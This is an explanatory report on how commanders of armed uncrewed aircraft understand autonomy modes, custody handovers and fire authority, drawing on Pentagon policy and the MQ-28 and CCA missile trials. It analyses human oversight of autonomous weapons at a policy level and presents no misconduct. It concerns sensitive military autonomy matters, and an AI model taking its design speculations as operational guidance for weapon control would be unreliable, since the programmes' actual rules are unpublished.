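# How Commanders' Understanding of Autonomy Modes and Fire Authority Affects Decisions to Fire from Unmanned Aircraft

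## What does it mean to command an armed unmanned aircraft from another aircraft?

Manned-unmanned teaming means using crewed and unmanned vehicles on one mission, with a person directing the unmanned ones. In air combat, that person is usually a fighter pilot directing one or more uncrewed jets that fly themselves and may carry missiles. The US Air Force calls these jets collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). Whoever is directing them at a given moment is their commander, regardless of rank. The commander may also be in a helicopter, a command aircraft or a ground station.

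Suppose a fighter pilot has sent an armed unmanned aircraft some distance ahead. A hostile aircraft appears on the pilot's display as a track, which is the position and movement data that sensors build up for one object. The hostile aircraft is within range of the unmanned aircraft, which has a missile ready. The pilot sent the unmanned aircraft forward to shoot, so he expects it to do so and turns to another problem. But its software releases a missile only on an order, and the pilot gives none. A minute later the hostile aircraft has gone. The radar and data connection worked, and the rules allowed the shot, but the pilot didn't realize that the unmanned aircraft needed an order from him to fire.

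### Directing an aircraft instead of flying it

That mistake is much harder to make with an ordinary remotely piloted drone. A Predator or Reaper has a pilot and a sensor operator on the ground, often a continent away. *Beyond Pixie Dust* (Penney, Olsen and Deptula, 2022), a proposal from a US air power think tank, describes how the aircraft transmits sensor data and the crew assesses it, decides what to do, and sends back control signals. Keeping one such patrol in the air around the clock takes roughly 200 people and a continuous high-capacity data link. If the link fails, the aircraft follows preset instructions, for example to fly a triangular pattern until fuel runs low and then head home. This is slow and expensive, but the crew does not have to wonder whether the drone is about to attack by itself.

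A fighter pilot has no attention to spare for continuously controlling a second aircraft. In teaming, the pilot therefore assigns a task and the unmanned aircraft's software works out the flying. *The Missing Pieces of NATO's Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* (Anderson, 2025) describes aircraft that carry out human commands without continuous control, where a command can be anything from a specific instruction to a general objective. The more general the command, the more the commander has to predict about what the aircraft will do. "Attack that track" is specific, while "Keep hostile fighters off the tanker" leaves open which fighters to engage, at what distance, and whether the aircraft should ask for approval before it shoots.

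### The steps of an engagement

An attack has at least six separate steps, and designers can assign each one to a person or to the machine.

| Step | When a person does it | When the machine does it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The pilot searches the sensor picture for new objects | Software scans and reports a new track |
| Identify | The pilot judges whether the track is hostile, friendly or neutral | Software compares the track with stored patterns and labels it |
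| Select | The pilot picks the target, the shooter and the weapon | Software ranks the targets and pairs one with a weapon |
| Authorise | Someone with the right to do so decides on a release at this target | Software checks the target against limits that people set earlier |
| Release | The pilot sends the launch order over the data link | Software launches the weapon once preset conditions hold |
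| Assess | The pilot looks for signs of a hit | Software compares sensor data from before and after |

The authorise row is a little misleading because its two entries describe different kinds of decision. A person who authorises a shot decides about one target that is there now. When the machine performs the check, it applies a decision that people made hours or months earlier about a whole class of targets that nobody had yet seen.

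Fire authority is the right to decide to release a weapon at a given target. A fire command is the order that tells the aircraft to release it. Both often come from the same person, but a pilot who can send the command may still have to ask someone else for the decision.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a system's work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They argued that designers can automate each of these steps to a different degree. They also warned that automation changes people's work as well as taking over some of it. For example, a pilot who no longer searches for targets must now keep track of what the software has found and what it will do about it.

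*Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs* (Saget, Legras and Coppin, 2008) applies the same thinking to unmanned vehicles. It divides each task into four stages (observe, orient, decide, act), each with its own set of operating modes, one of which must be active at any time. One task in its illustration has one mode for observing, two each for orienting and deciding, and three for acting. If every combination is allowed, there are 1 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 ways to run that task. The six steps in the table, with only two options each, give 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Most of the 64 would not be sensible, but enough would be that the question "is this aircraft autonomous?" is almost no use to a pilot.

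*Beyond Pixie Dust* describes a notional "missile truck", an uncrewed aircraft that carries extra missiles for a crewed fighter. Penney and colleagues rate autonomy from level 1 (little automation) to level 5 (full autonomy), with separate ratings for flying, for mission tasks such as using weapons, and for teamwork. The missile truck needs level 3 or higher for flying because it has to take off, hold formation and land with nobody at the controls. Level 1 is enough for mission tasks, with the human lead choosing the weapon, the target and when to fire. A pilot therefore couldn't tell from how well the aircraft flies what it would do when faced with a hostile track.

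### Capability, mode and permission

"Can it fire?" has three possible meanings, and pilots, engineers and lawyers will tend to hear different ones.

An engineer is likely to take the question to be about capability, meaning what the aircraft can technically do with its present sensors, software and weapons. Capability depends on the situation as well as the design. The simplest missile truck cannot manoeuvre itself into a better launch position, so a fire command may achieve little if the aircraft is at a bad angle when it receives it. Penney and colleagues also describe an intercept in which the target turns more sharply than the unmanned aircraft's scripted manoeuvre allows for. The aircraft then flies straight on and gives the opponent the advantage, whereas a more adaptable aircraft would turn earlier or switch tactics.

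The second meaning concerns the autonomy mode, the system setting that determines which tasks the aircraft does alone and which need a person's input. Software that can choose a target and launch a missile will do neither if the current mode blocks it. Unlike capability, modes also raise the question of who may change them. Saget and colleagues treat this as a second level of authority, above the authority to do the task itself, and note that operator and machine may favour different modes. This second level matters a great deal with weapons, because somebody who switches an aircraft into a mode where it fires without further orders has in effect approved shots at targets that have not appeared yet.

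The third meaning is permission, which comes from the rules of engagement, the orders that set when, where and against whom a force may use weapons. Parts of these rules are easy to write into software. Anderson lists geographic safe zones, lists of sensitive targets, safe-distance charts and estimates of collateral damage as parameters that NATO rules already state in measurable form. Other parts look much harder to encode, such as judging whether an approaching aircraft intends to attack.

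Unlike capability and mode, permission does not physically limit what the aircraft can do. A capable aircraft in a mode that lets it act can launch a missile even when the rules forbid it, unless engineers have built the relevant rule into the software as a limit. Permission also cannot make an aircraft fire when it is in the wrong mode. In the hypothetical case, the aircraft was capable and the rules permitted the shot, but the aircraft was in the wrong mode, which one order would have changed.

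Even careful writing can blur these distinctions. Penney and colleagues say that humans will verify and consent to any use of weapons by the unmanned aircraft, but later describe a highly autonomous "smart wingman" that manages its own sensors and "takes its own shots". These statements are consistent if the first is about permission and the second is about capability, since the aircraft could work out the whole shot and still need human consent to fire. But a pilot who remembered only the second statement would enter combat with the same belief that caused the problem described above.

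### Hold, consent and veto

Three modes are enough to describe most of what can go wrong. Their names are simplified labels, not the settings of any real aircraft.

In hold mode the aircraft may track targets but cannot fire. In consent mode it may prepare or propose an attack, but it fires only after a fire command. In veto mode it fires within preset limits unless a person stops it. Automation researchers have long called the last two "management by consent" and "management by exception".

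What separates them in practice is the effect of the commander's silence. Suppose the aircraft has a valid target in range and the rules permit an attack:

| Mode | The commander does nothing | The commander gives a fire command | The commander orders a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | No release | No release until someone changes the mode | No release |
| Consent | No release | Release | No release |
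| Veto | Release, if the target falls within the limits | Release | No release, if the order arrives in time |

The pilot in the hypothetical case did nothing, which would have led to a shot in veto mode but not in consent mode. In hold mode, even a prompt fire command would have failed, and the pilot would have needed time to work out why. The opposite error has worse consequences, because a pilot who believes the aircraft is in consent mode when it is in veto mode will assume that staying silent prevents a shot.

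People use the phrase "on the loop" for different modes. Penney and colleagues and Anderson place the human "on the loop" of a teamed aircraft and have that human approve attacks, which is consent mode. Elsewhere the phrase usually describes a person who supervises a weapon that will fire unless stopped, which is veto mode. Two officers could therefore agree that a human will be on the loop, but if the human says nothing, one could expect the aircraft to hold fire and the other could expect it to fire.

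Real systems are likely to mix the modes in the table. An aircraft might run in veto mode against missiles heading for its own formation and in consent mode against everything else, or change mode as it crosses a line on the map. A veto also depends on having enough time and a working data link. Saget and colleagues distinguish automatic landing "with veto" from automatic landing in which no intervention is possible. If the link fails, the first becomes the second unless the designers have provided for that case. An aircraft in consent mode has to wait if it loses the link, because it cannot receive consent.

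### What the commander knows, expects and relies on

Commanders cannot see the software, so they decide whether to give a fire command using a mental model, a working picture of how a system behaves that they use to predict what it will do next. For a teamed aircraft, the important part of this model is what the commander expects the aircraft to do in each mode. For example, the commander may expect it to shoot, ask whether to shoot, or keep tracking when a hostile track comes within range. The pilot in the hypothetical case had a false expectation of this kind, an instance of what researchers call mode confusion.

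People easily confuse a pilot's mental model of the system with trust, which is the willingness to rely on the system when the outcome is uncertain and a mistake could do harm. The pilot in the example trusted the aircraft completely, and that trust did harm because it was based on an inaccurate mental model. Another pilot might know exactly what consent mode does, receive a correct proposal to attack, and still delay approving it because they doubt that the software can tell a hostile aircraft from an airliner. That pilot has an accurate mental model but low trust. Whether the low trust is a fault depends on how well the software makes that distinction. Researchers call trust calibrated when a person's reliance matches the system's reliability.

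The standard definition of situation awareness, by the engineer Mica Endsley, is perceiving what is in the surroundings, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen shortly. The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) lists this definition among several. Another on the list, by Harwood and colleagues, includes knowledge of who is in charge. That addition is useful for teamed aircraft because the current mode and the current holder of fire authority are as much a part of the situation as the enemy's position.

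Projecting what the aircraft will do next depends on the pilot's mental model. A pilot can read "consent" on the display and know the current mode, but predict the wrong behavior because they believe that in consent mode the aircraft asks once and then fires if nobody answers. Another pilot may know precisely what each mode does but miss the moment when the mode changed. Both end up waiting for a shot that never comes, but a larger mode label would help only the second pilot. Endsley makes roughly this distinction in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, where displays of what the system is doing and about to do support situation awareness, while explanations mostly describe what it did and build mental models.

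The three are not independent, however. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists the mental model and trust, along with the display and the way people interact with the automation, among the factors that decades of research have found important for good situation awareness. The National Academies also expect the mental model to become harder to maintain, because an aircraft's capabilities and likely actions in a given situation can change if its software learns, and time for training people may be short. Penney and colleagues point out that software at their two highest levels may respond differently to the same inputs on different occasions, even if it does not learn in service.

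That would limit how exactly a commander could predict the aircraft's manoeuvres, but it need not make weapon use equally hard to predict. Designers can let the flying vary and still set a fixed rule that no missile is launched without a fire command. The commander would then know who has to act before a shot, even without knowing exactly how the aircraft will turn next.

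## Who can order these aircraft to fire, and what do they do without an order?

The U.S. Air Force's July 2026 press release, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. If that holds in service, a CCA will not fire without its commander's order, which rules out veto mode.

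In the same release, General Dale White, the Pentagon's manager for critical major weapon systems, says that the aircraft can carry out the weapon employment sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements fit together if a person decides to fire a missile and the aircraft then handles the steps up to launch. The parameters determine how much freedom the aircraft has. If a pilot orders a shot at one track within the next thirty seconds, the pilot has chosen the target, but if the pilot allows shots at anything hostile inside a box on the map for the next hour, the aircraft chooses the targets. The Air Force's first statement suggests that it has something like the thirty-second order in mind, but it has not published which parameters a pilot can set.

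### What the Pentagon's policy requires

The Air Force's rule for CCA is stricter than the Department of Defense policy above it. That policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) notes that "appropriate levels" has no formal definition. US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the setting.

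The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. A system that an operator can step in and stop, which is veto mode, still counts as autonomous but is called "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, which is close to consent mode.

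The semi-autonomous category is wider than many pilots would guess. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and prioritise targets by itself, and it may also choose when to fire. The operator only has to choose the target, which can be a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft. If a pilot designated four hostile jets flying together, the unmanned aircraft could choose the order and timing of its shots without further input, and the Pentagon would still call it semi-autonomous. A pilot who had learned that "semi-autonomous" means the aircraft needs approval for each shot would be surprised when it fired a second missile without asking.

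It is also uncertain what counts as part of a target group. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that has scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and says it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks individually. Fighters split up much faster than tanks, so the same question would probably come up more often in the air.

Autonomous weapons, including those that also have semi-autonomous modes, normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons that fire only at materiel (equipment, not people) to defend crewed aircraft locally against sudden or massed attacks, or to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles. A CCA that shot down missiles heading for itself or its lead fighter without waiting for an order might therefore not need those officials'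 approval. For now, the Air Force's rule forbids CCAs to fire without an order, but a pilot who knew the directive better than the rule might well expect the aircraft to defend the formation unprompted.

Several requirements affect what operators believe about the system. The display must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. It must also give clear feedback on the system's status. The armed services must train operators and commanders to understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. A display that met these requirements would have helped the pilot in the hypothetical case, who didn't know that the aircraft was waiting for an order. For weapons that go through the senior review, officials verify the display and the training before fielding. A purely semi-autonomous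 CCA would skip that review, so the service buying the aircraft would be responsible for checking both.

The Department of Defense directive counts human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of failure, so it covers mode confusion. It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage, but it has no term for a shot that should have been fired and wasn't. Its closest statement is that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets.

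The rules described above come from the directive's January 2023 text, which may no longer be in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. The rules pilots learned in training about who must approve what could therefore change within a single posting.

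The order met resistance in the Senate. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks a rapid update could pose to US and allied personnel, and asked what would offset those risks if a revision shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority.

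Other governments' published positions are less detailed. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as appropriate judgement and care with "clear human responsibility". Forty-two states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. Australia did not join them, and The Cove describes its position as permissive in form and aligned with AUKUS, its defence pact with Britain and the United States. An officer could defend either consent mode or veto mode under most of these phrases, and none helps determine which member of a mixed formation gives the order.

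### The MQ-28 shot, step by step

An Australian trial gives the most detailed public example of how that works in practice. On 8 December 2025, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet made by Boeing, destroyed a jet-powered target drone over the Woomera range in South Australia with an AIM-120, a radar-guided medium-range missile. The War Zone's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* reported at the time that officials had released few details, and that it was unclear whether the MQ-28 had found the target with its own sensors or received the target's location over a data link.

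According to Boeing's account in ASDNews, *Boeing, RAAF Achieve CCA Missile Fire from MQ-28 Ghost Bat*, three aircraft took off from separate locations: the MQ-28, an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter, and an E-7A Wedgetail, a radar aircraft whose crew can direct other aircraft in flight. Once they were airborne, an operator aboard the E-7A took "custodianship" of the MQ-28, overseeing safety and the engagement. Custodianship, or custody, is the responsibility for directing an unmanned aircraft, and it can pass from one operator to another in flight.

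The F/A-18F then flew in combat formation with the MQ-28, provided sensor coverage, and identified and tracked the target. All three aircraft shared the targeting data. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A, and fired.

Set against the six steps of an engagement, Boeing's account leaves several blanks:

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Detect | Probably the F/A-18F, which provided the sensor coverage |
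| Identify | The F/A-18F |
| Select | Boeing does not say who chose the target or paired it with the MQ-28 |
| Authorise | The E-7A |
| Release | The MQ-28 launched the missile after authorisation, but Boeing does not say who or what set the moment |
| Assess | Boeing does not say |

The F/A-18F crew were flying beside the MQ-28 and had found its target, but the E-7A crew approved the shot. A fighter crew in that position would be wrong to assume that leading the formation gave them fire authority. If they assumed that the E-7A crew had already approved the shot because they had the same targeting data, they might say nothing while the MQ-28 waited for approval.

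How much the MQ-28 did alone is also unclear. It "adjusted its position", but Boeing does not say whether its software chose the new position or a person sent it there. Boeing calls the event an "autonomous weapon engagement". Under the Pentagon's definitions it looks semi-autonomous, because the aircraft waited for authorisation before it fired, assuming that a person also picked the target. Boeing seems to use "autonomous" for the flying and the handling of the engagement, but a reader could easily take it to cover the decision to shoot as well.

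Australia and Boeing successfully tested one way of dividing the work, but the trial was a planned event with a single target drone, and the MQ-28 carried one missile. The crews had presumably gone over who would do what before take-off. In combat, the E-7A might be out of contact or busy with another fight, and in its account of the trial, Boeing does not say who would authorise the shot then.

### The American shots at digital targets

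The US Air Force has announced two firings of an AIM-120 missile from CCA, both over the Mojave Desert. Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury carried out the first in July 2026. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) reports that the missile was inert and the target was "digital" rather than a real aircraft. Anduril called the test an end-to-end strike beyond line of sight. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the missile "was tracking the target", but gave no further details, citing operational security.

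On 30 November the Air Force announced that the YFQ-42A Vengeance, built by General Atomics, had also fired a missile. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reports that the aircraft fired it from an internal weapons bay, also at a digital target.

Both aircraft went through earlier tests that are more informative about command than the shots are. They first carried inert missiles without releasing them, so engineers could check how the aircraft handled. The U.S. Air Force then tested the data link between the YFQ-44A and its weapon in a simulated environment, to ensure that the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, quotes nearly the same wording about the YFQ-42A.

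Those tests are evidence of how a CCA responds to an operator's command, but a commander also needs to know what it does without one. The Air Force may well have tested this, for example by presenting a valid target and withholding the order to fire, but it has not reported doing so. For now, the public evidence that a CCA holds its fire without an order is the Air Force's statement that it will.

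A digital target also removes much of the difficulty of deciding whether to fire. Nobody had to worry that the track was an airliner, and a mistaken release would only have sent an inert missile into secluded airspace. The firings show that a missile separates safely and that the electronic chain from aircraft to missile works, but not whether a commander in a fight would know whose turn it was to act. This question will soon matter to many more crews, since Rogoway reports that the Air Force has ordered both aircraft into production and wants at least 500 by 2032.

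### Fighter, command aircraft or ground

The Air Force has not said where the operator for the July shot was, but it was probably on the ground, because no fighter pilot had controlled a YFQ-44A in flight by then. D'Urso (2026) explains in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that both types of CCA flew alongside crewed fighters during the summer, but the fighters were not controlling them. Anyone watching a YFQ-44A in formation with an F-35 that July could easily have thought the F-35 pilot was in charge of it.

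That changed in early October 2026, when the pilot of an F-22 fighter took control of a single YFQ-44A. The Air Force described the pilot as an airborne "quarterback" who issued "high-level tactical directives", which the aircraft's autonomy software then carried out. The flight included "dynamic" manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. D'Urso does not report whether those tasks included a simulated missile launch and, if so, what the pilot had to do to trigger it. This matters because a high-level directive can leave open whether the aircraft needs approval before it fires.

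In no publicly reported American test has a fighter pilot ordered an unmanned aircraft to fire a weapon. The F-22 pilot directed a CCA with no reported weapon release, and the Air Force has not reported that a fighter pilot ordered either missile shot. A fighter pilot ordering a real shot is therefore the case with the least evidence, and it is also the most important one because the Air Force plans to pair its CCA with the F-22 first.

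A commander can also ride in another aircraft without flying it. Lockheed Martin tested this, apparently in late 2024, with two L-29 jets standing in for drones. The War Zone's *Skunk Works Tests See AI-Enabled L-29 Jets* describes how a "battle manager" aboard a third jet, an L-39, assigned targets to the L-29s through a touchscreen. AI software sent commands directly to the L-29s' autopilots, and the two jets worked together to defeat two mock enemy jets, using simulated sensors and weapons. It was Lockheed's third test of this kind and the first with a person overseeing the software in real time.

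The battle manager's main act was to assign a target, and it isn't clear how much that authorised. Assigning the target was in effect the fire command if the L-29s then took their simulated shots without further approval, but only a tasking if they needed consent first. Either design would count as semi-autonomous under the directive, because a person selected the target in both. But a commander who moved from one to the other would have to unlearn a habit, since the same tap on the screen would launch a missile from one aircraft and only point the other at its target.

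Where commanders sit also affects how much attention they can give to such differences. The battle manager did not have to fly the L-39. Michael Atwood of General Atomics, who flew in a jet with a tablet for controlling drones, found it "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone operate its weapons and think about a second aircraft. John Clark, then head of the Lockheed division that ran the L-29 tests, said touch-based interfaces were perhaps the fastest way to begin experimenting but "may not be the end state". An E-7A has operators aboard who don't fly it, so it is a natural place to put custody. According to a Boeing executive quoted by The War Zone, an E-7A had controlled two live MQ-28s and a virtual one together before the Woomera shot.

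### What a change of custody settles

A transfer of custody determines whose directions the unmanned aircraft follows. At Woomera, someone else, presumably a ground crew, must have been responsible for the MQ-28 before the E-7A operator took over. After the transfer, the E-7A crew had both custody and the power to authorise the shot. A crew who had flown only in that trial might conclude that the two always go together.

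Directive 3000.09 refers to people who authorise the use of these weapons, direct their use, or operate them, and it holds all of them to the same duty of care. It does not require one person to do all three jobs, so three people in three places can share them. An F-22 pilot could have custody of a CCA, steer it into a firing position, and still need a decision from a command aircraft before it fires. If the pilot believes that custody includes fire authority, they will discover the mistake when the CCA is already in position to fire.

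Approvals given before a handover are a harder problem. Suppose an operator on the ground selects a flight of four hostile jets and approves an attack on them. Two minutes later, before the CCA is in range, an F-22 pilot takes custody. The CCA might keep the approval and fire once it gets close enough, so the pilot would see it launch a missile without having approved the attack. Or it might cancel all approvals at the handover, and a pilot who thought the approval still stood would wait for a shot that the CCA was not going to take.

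The directive seems to allow both designs. A semi-autonomous weapon must engage only targets selected by "an operator", and the definition does not require this to be the operator now in charge. The Air Force's rule does not decide the matter either, since a human would have made the decision to release in both cases. The rule requires the operator to keep command and control at all times, but a handover involves two operators. It is also unclear what happens to the aircraft's mode. An aircraft that was in hold mode under its last commander could stay in hold or switch to a default setting when the next one takes over, and none of the public accounts of these tests specifies which.

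### What the programmes have not published

The Department of Defense requires testers to identify new "operating states" of a weapon system after its software changes, and to test each new or revised state. Changes to how a system can move between states may require repeating the operational tests of the whole system. A programme that follows these rules should therefore have a full list of its modes and of what triggers each change, which would answer many of these questions. No such list is public for the YFQ-42A, YFQ-44A or MQ-28, so nobody outside the programmes can check how well "hold", "consent" and "veto" describe these aircraft.

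The programmes also have not disclosed what an armed aircraft does when it loses its data connection to the commander (a lost link). The 2023 directive lists degraded communications as a cause of failure but has no separate rule for them. Its general rule is that a system must end an engagement or get further input from an operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. An aircraft that could not stay within those limits would have to stop if its link was down, because it could not get that input. But if the link failed just after a fire command and the target was still within the limits, the rule would seem to let the aircraft finish the attack. Before sending a second aircraft after the same target, a commander who lost contact after sending an order would need to know whether the first aircraft would stop or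 finish the attack.

The same rule also leaves open how long an approval lasts. It implies that every approval has some limit in time and space but gives no figures. An approval could lapse after ten seconds or last until the target leaves a set area. Pilots will stop paying attention too early if they overestimate how long their approval lasts, and if they underestimate it, they may think an attack will not happen when it is still going ahead.

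The Pentagon has not disclosed whether CCA have gone through its senior review. DefenseScoop (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been, were or would be subject to it. Knowing would help show whether CCA have an autonomous mode, because an aircraft with one usually needs the review and a purely semi-autonomous aircraft does not. Just Security notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous in the field "by doctrine and policy alone". Its example is Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still decide whether it attacks. The Air Force has not said whether CCA software is unable to fire without an order or has that ability switched off.

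## Where do commanders get their picture of what the aircraft will do?

Pilots who will command CCA will learn more about the modes than the programmes have published, but few have flown with a CCA. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that in December 2026 the US Air Force still had problems to solve before it could field any CCA operationally. Most future commanders will therefore form their first picture of what the aircraft will do from instructors, manuals, simulators, whatever they have read, and comparisons with things they already know.

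### Comparisons with familiar things

A pilot who hears that a CCA is a "loyal wingman" will probably expect different behaviour from one who hears that it is an extra weapons bay. The comparisons differ most on what happens when the commander says nothing:

| Familiar thing | If the person in charge says nothing | Closest mode |
|---|---|---|
| Human wingman | May fire, if the leader has already cleared the attack | Veto, once cleared |
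| Missile under the wing | Stays there | Consent |
| Missile in flight | Carries on towards the target | None, because someone has already ordered the shot |
| Autopilot | Keeps doing what the pilot last set | Whichever mode the pilot last set |
| Remotely piloted drone | Does not fire | Consent |
| Handled dog | Waits on the leash, but acts on its training once released | Hold, then veto |

A human wingman has attended the same briefing as the leader, listens to the same radio, and can often tell from a turn what the leader wants. If the leader has cleared the wingman to attack, that clearance stays in force when the leader says nothing more. The pilot in the hypothetical case, who sent an armed aircraft forward and expected it to shoot, thought of it roughly as a human wingman.

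In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, Lieutenant Commander Mark Jbeily, a US Navy tactics instructor, describes two features of human wingmen that he would like pilotless ones to share. A pilot's wings show that the person has been through an established training pipeline and will behave in a standard way, and the leader can ask a wingman after a flight why they did something. It is reasonable to expect software to be predictable, since it could well be more repeatable than a person. But two human pilots can predict each other partly because they had the same training, and a CCA's commander doesn't share that background with its software.

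U.S. Air Force leaders have also compared CCA to equipment. In the U.S. Air Force's *CCA Background Briefing Transcript* (2022), one general describes an "extra weapons bay" and another calls the aircraft an "extension" of what a crewed aircraft can do. The U.S. Air Force's *Kendall outlines clear path for modernizing Air, Space Forces* reports that Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, likened them to remotely controlled versions of the pods and weapons that fighters carry under their wings. A missile under the wing stays there until the pilot launches it, so the comparison fits consent mode, in which the CCA does not fire until a person authorises it. The comparison is a less reliable guide to who gives that authorisation. A fighter pilot normally launches the weapons on their own wings, but at Woomera the F/A-18F crew flew beside the MQ-28 while someone in the E-7A authorised its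 shot. The comparison is also misleading if the pilot thinks of sending the CCA forward as the launch, because a missile in flight needs no further permission, while a CCA in consent mode still does.

Autopilots give pilots the more useful habit of checking what they have set. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) also think that experience with ordinary autopilots probably raised test pilots' trust in a new self-flying system before they had used it, and may have raised their expectations. But a pilot who dislikes what an autopilot is doing can take the controls, while the commander of a CCA can only send orders.

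Australia's defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, called the MQ-28 "more than a drone" in the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Woomera* (2025). He explained that an operator typically pilots a drone constantly, whereas the MQ-28 is autonomous and can act as a loyal wingman. That describes the flying fairly, but a listener who stops thinking of the aircraft as a drone may stop believing not only that someone steers it all the time, which is false, but also that someone has to order it to fire, which was true at Woomera.

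Americans often call the commander a quarterback, after the player who directs the attack in American football. Trevithick (2026), in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*, uses the word for the F-22, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test* uses it for the E-7A at Woomera. Only the E-7A's crew has authorised a live shot in any public account, so a pilot can't tell from the word whether the job includes fire authority.

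These comparisons come from interviews, speeches and press releases, which are weak evidence of what pilots believe in the cockpit.

### The dog and its handler

Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that people who direct autonomous systems in war should see themselves as handlers, like those of combat dogs, rather than as users of a tool.

Wood starts from the difficulty of seeing how advanced software reaches its outputs. Explanations generated by the software help only if people trust them, and people may lose that trust when an explanation turns out to be wrong. People already rely on dogs and on each other without seeing how they make decisions, and Wood thinks this reliance comes from familiarity. A handler can work with a dog without knowing why it behaves as it does, but must be able to predict which situations will make it go wrong. Wood therefore wants handlers to be present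 while engineers train the software, try to trick or break it themselves, and stay involved in repairs after a mission. The handler also decides when to "take off the leash" and is responsible for what follows.

Wood rejects two other comparisons. Some writers have likened autonomous weapons to child soldiers, which Wood thinks suggests too much unpredictability and brings in the moral wrongs of using children in war. Military writers also compare close teams of people and machines to a centaur, half human and half horse. Wood accepts that this has been useful but objects that fusing human and machine hides how much the machine does without anyone directing it at that moment. The same objection seems to apply to calling a CCA an "extension" of a fighter.

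An example from Wood illustrates the problem of general commands. A hunting retriever and a guide dog will both obey "fetch", but the retriever will run straight for the object while the guide dog will first make sure its owner is safe. Two CCA with different software could likewise carry out the same order in very different ways.

Wood also describes where the comparison with dogs fails. A fault in networked software can affect many aircraft at once, whereas a dog's mistake usually involves only that dog. Dogs err out of fear or frenzy, while software fails because of programming mistakes, bad training data or enemy jamming, so a handler has to watch for different warning signs. Handlers can also become too attached to their machines. Wood cites a bomb disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot, although such machines are meant to take risks in place of people.

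The comparison is also weak for decisions to fire, because a handler can see whether the leash is on and usually nobody else takes it off, while a commander learns an aircraft's mode from a display and someone else may have changed it. A released dog also doesn't ask permission before biting, so the comparison has no good equivalent of consent mode, the closest of the three modes to the Air Force's stated rule for CCA. Familiarity may be the best available guide to how an aircraft will manoeuvre or what will confuse its sensors, but it is a poor substitute for knowing the rule on whether the aircraft needs an order to fire.

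Wood outlines this proposal but doesn't test it in an experiment. It would also be hard to carry out with hundreds of aircraft, since few fighter pilots could spend months watching engineers train software. However, Wood suggests pairing a person with one AI program and loading that program into different aircraft, so that the person would still be working with a familiar program after an aircraft was lost.

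### Manuals, checklists and briefings

Formal instruction can give a commander that rule in exact words, but its parts usually come from different sources. A manual would describe what each mode does, a checklist would confirm which mode a crew set before take-off, the rules of engagement cover what the force may attack, and the pre-mission briefing should settle who has fire authority that day. A briefing sentence such as "you are cleared to engage hostile aircraft" gives the pilot permission, but the pilot could easily take it to mean that the CCA will now engage them too.

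Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, personnel are expected to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, but Wood points out that the directive does not explore how they should get it. At a 2023 conference panel, retired general David Deptula said that autonomy "still remains pretty opaque to the pilots out there" (Air & Space Forces Association, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Vectors ASC23 Transcript*, 2023). His remark was part of a question to industry rather than a survey finding, and instruction may have improved since.

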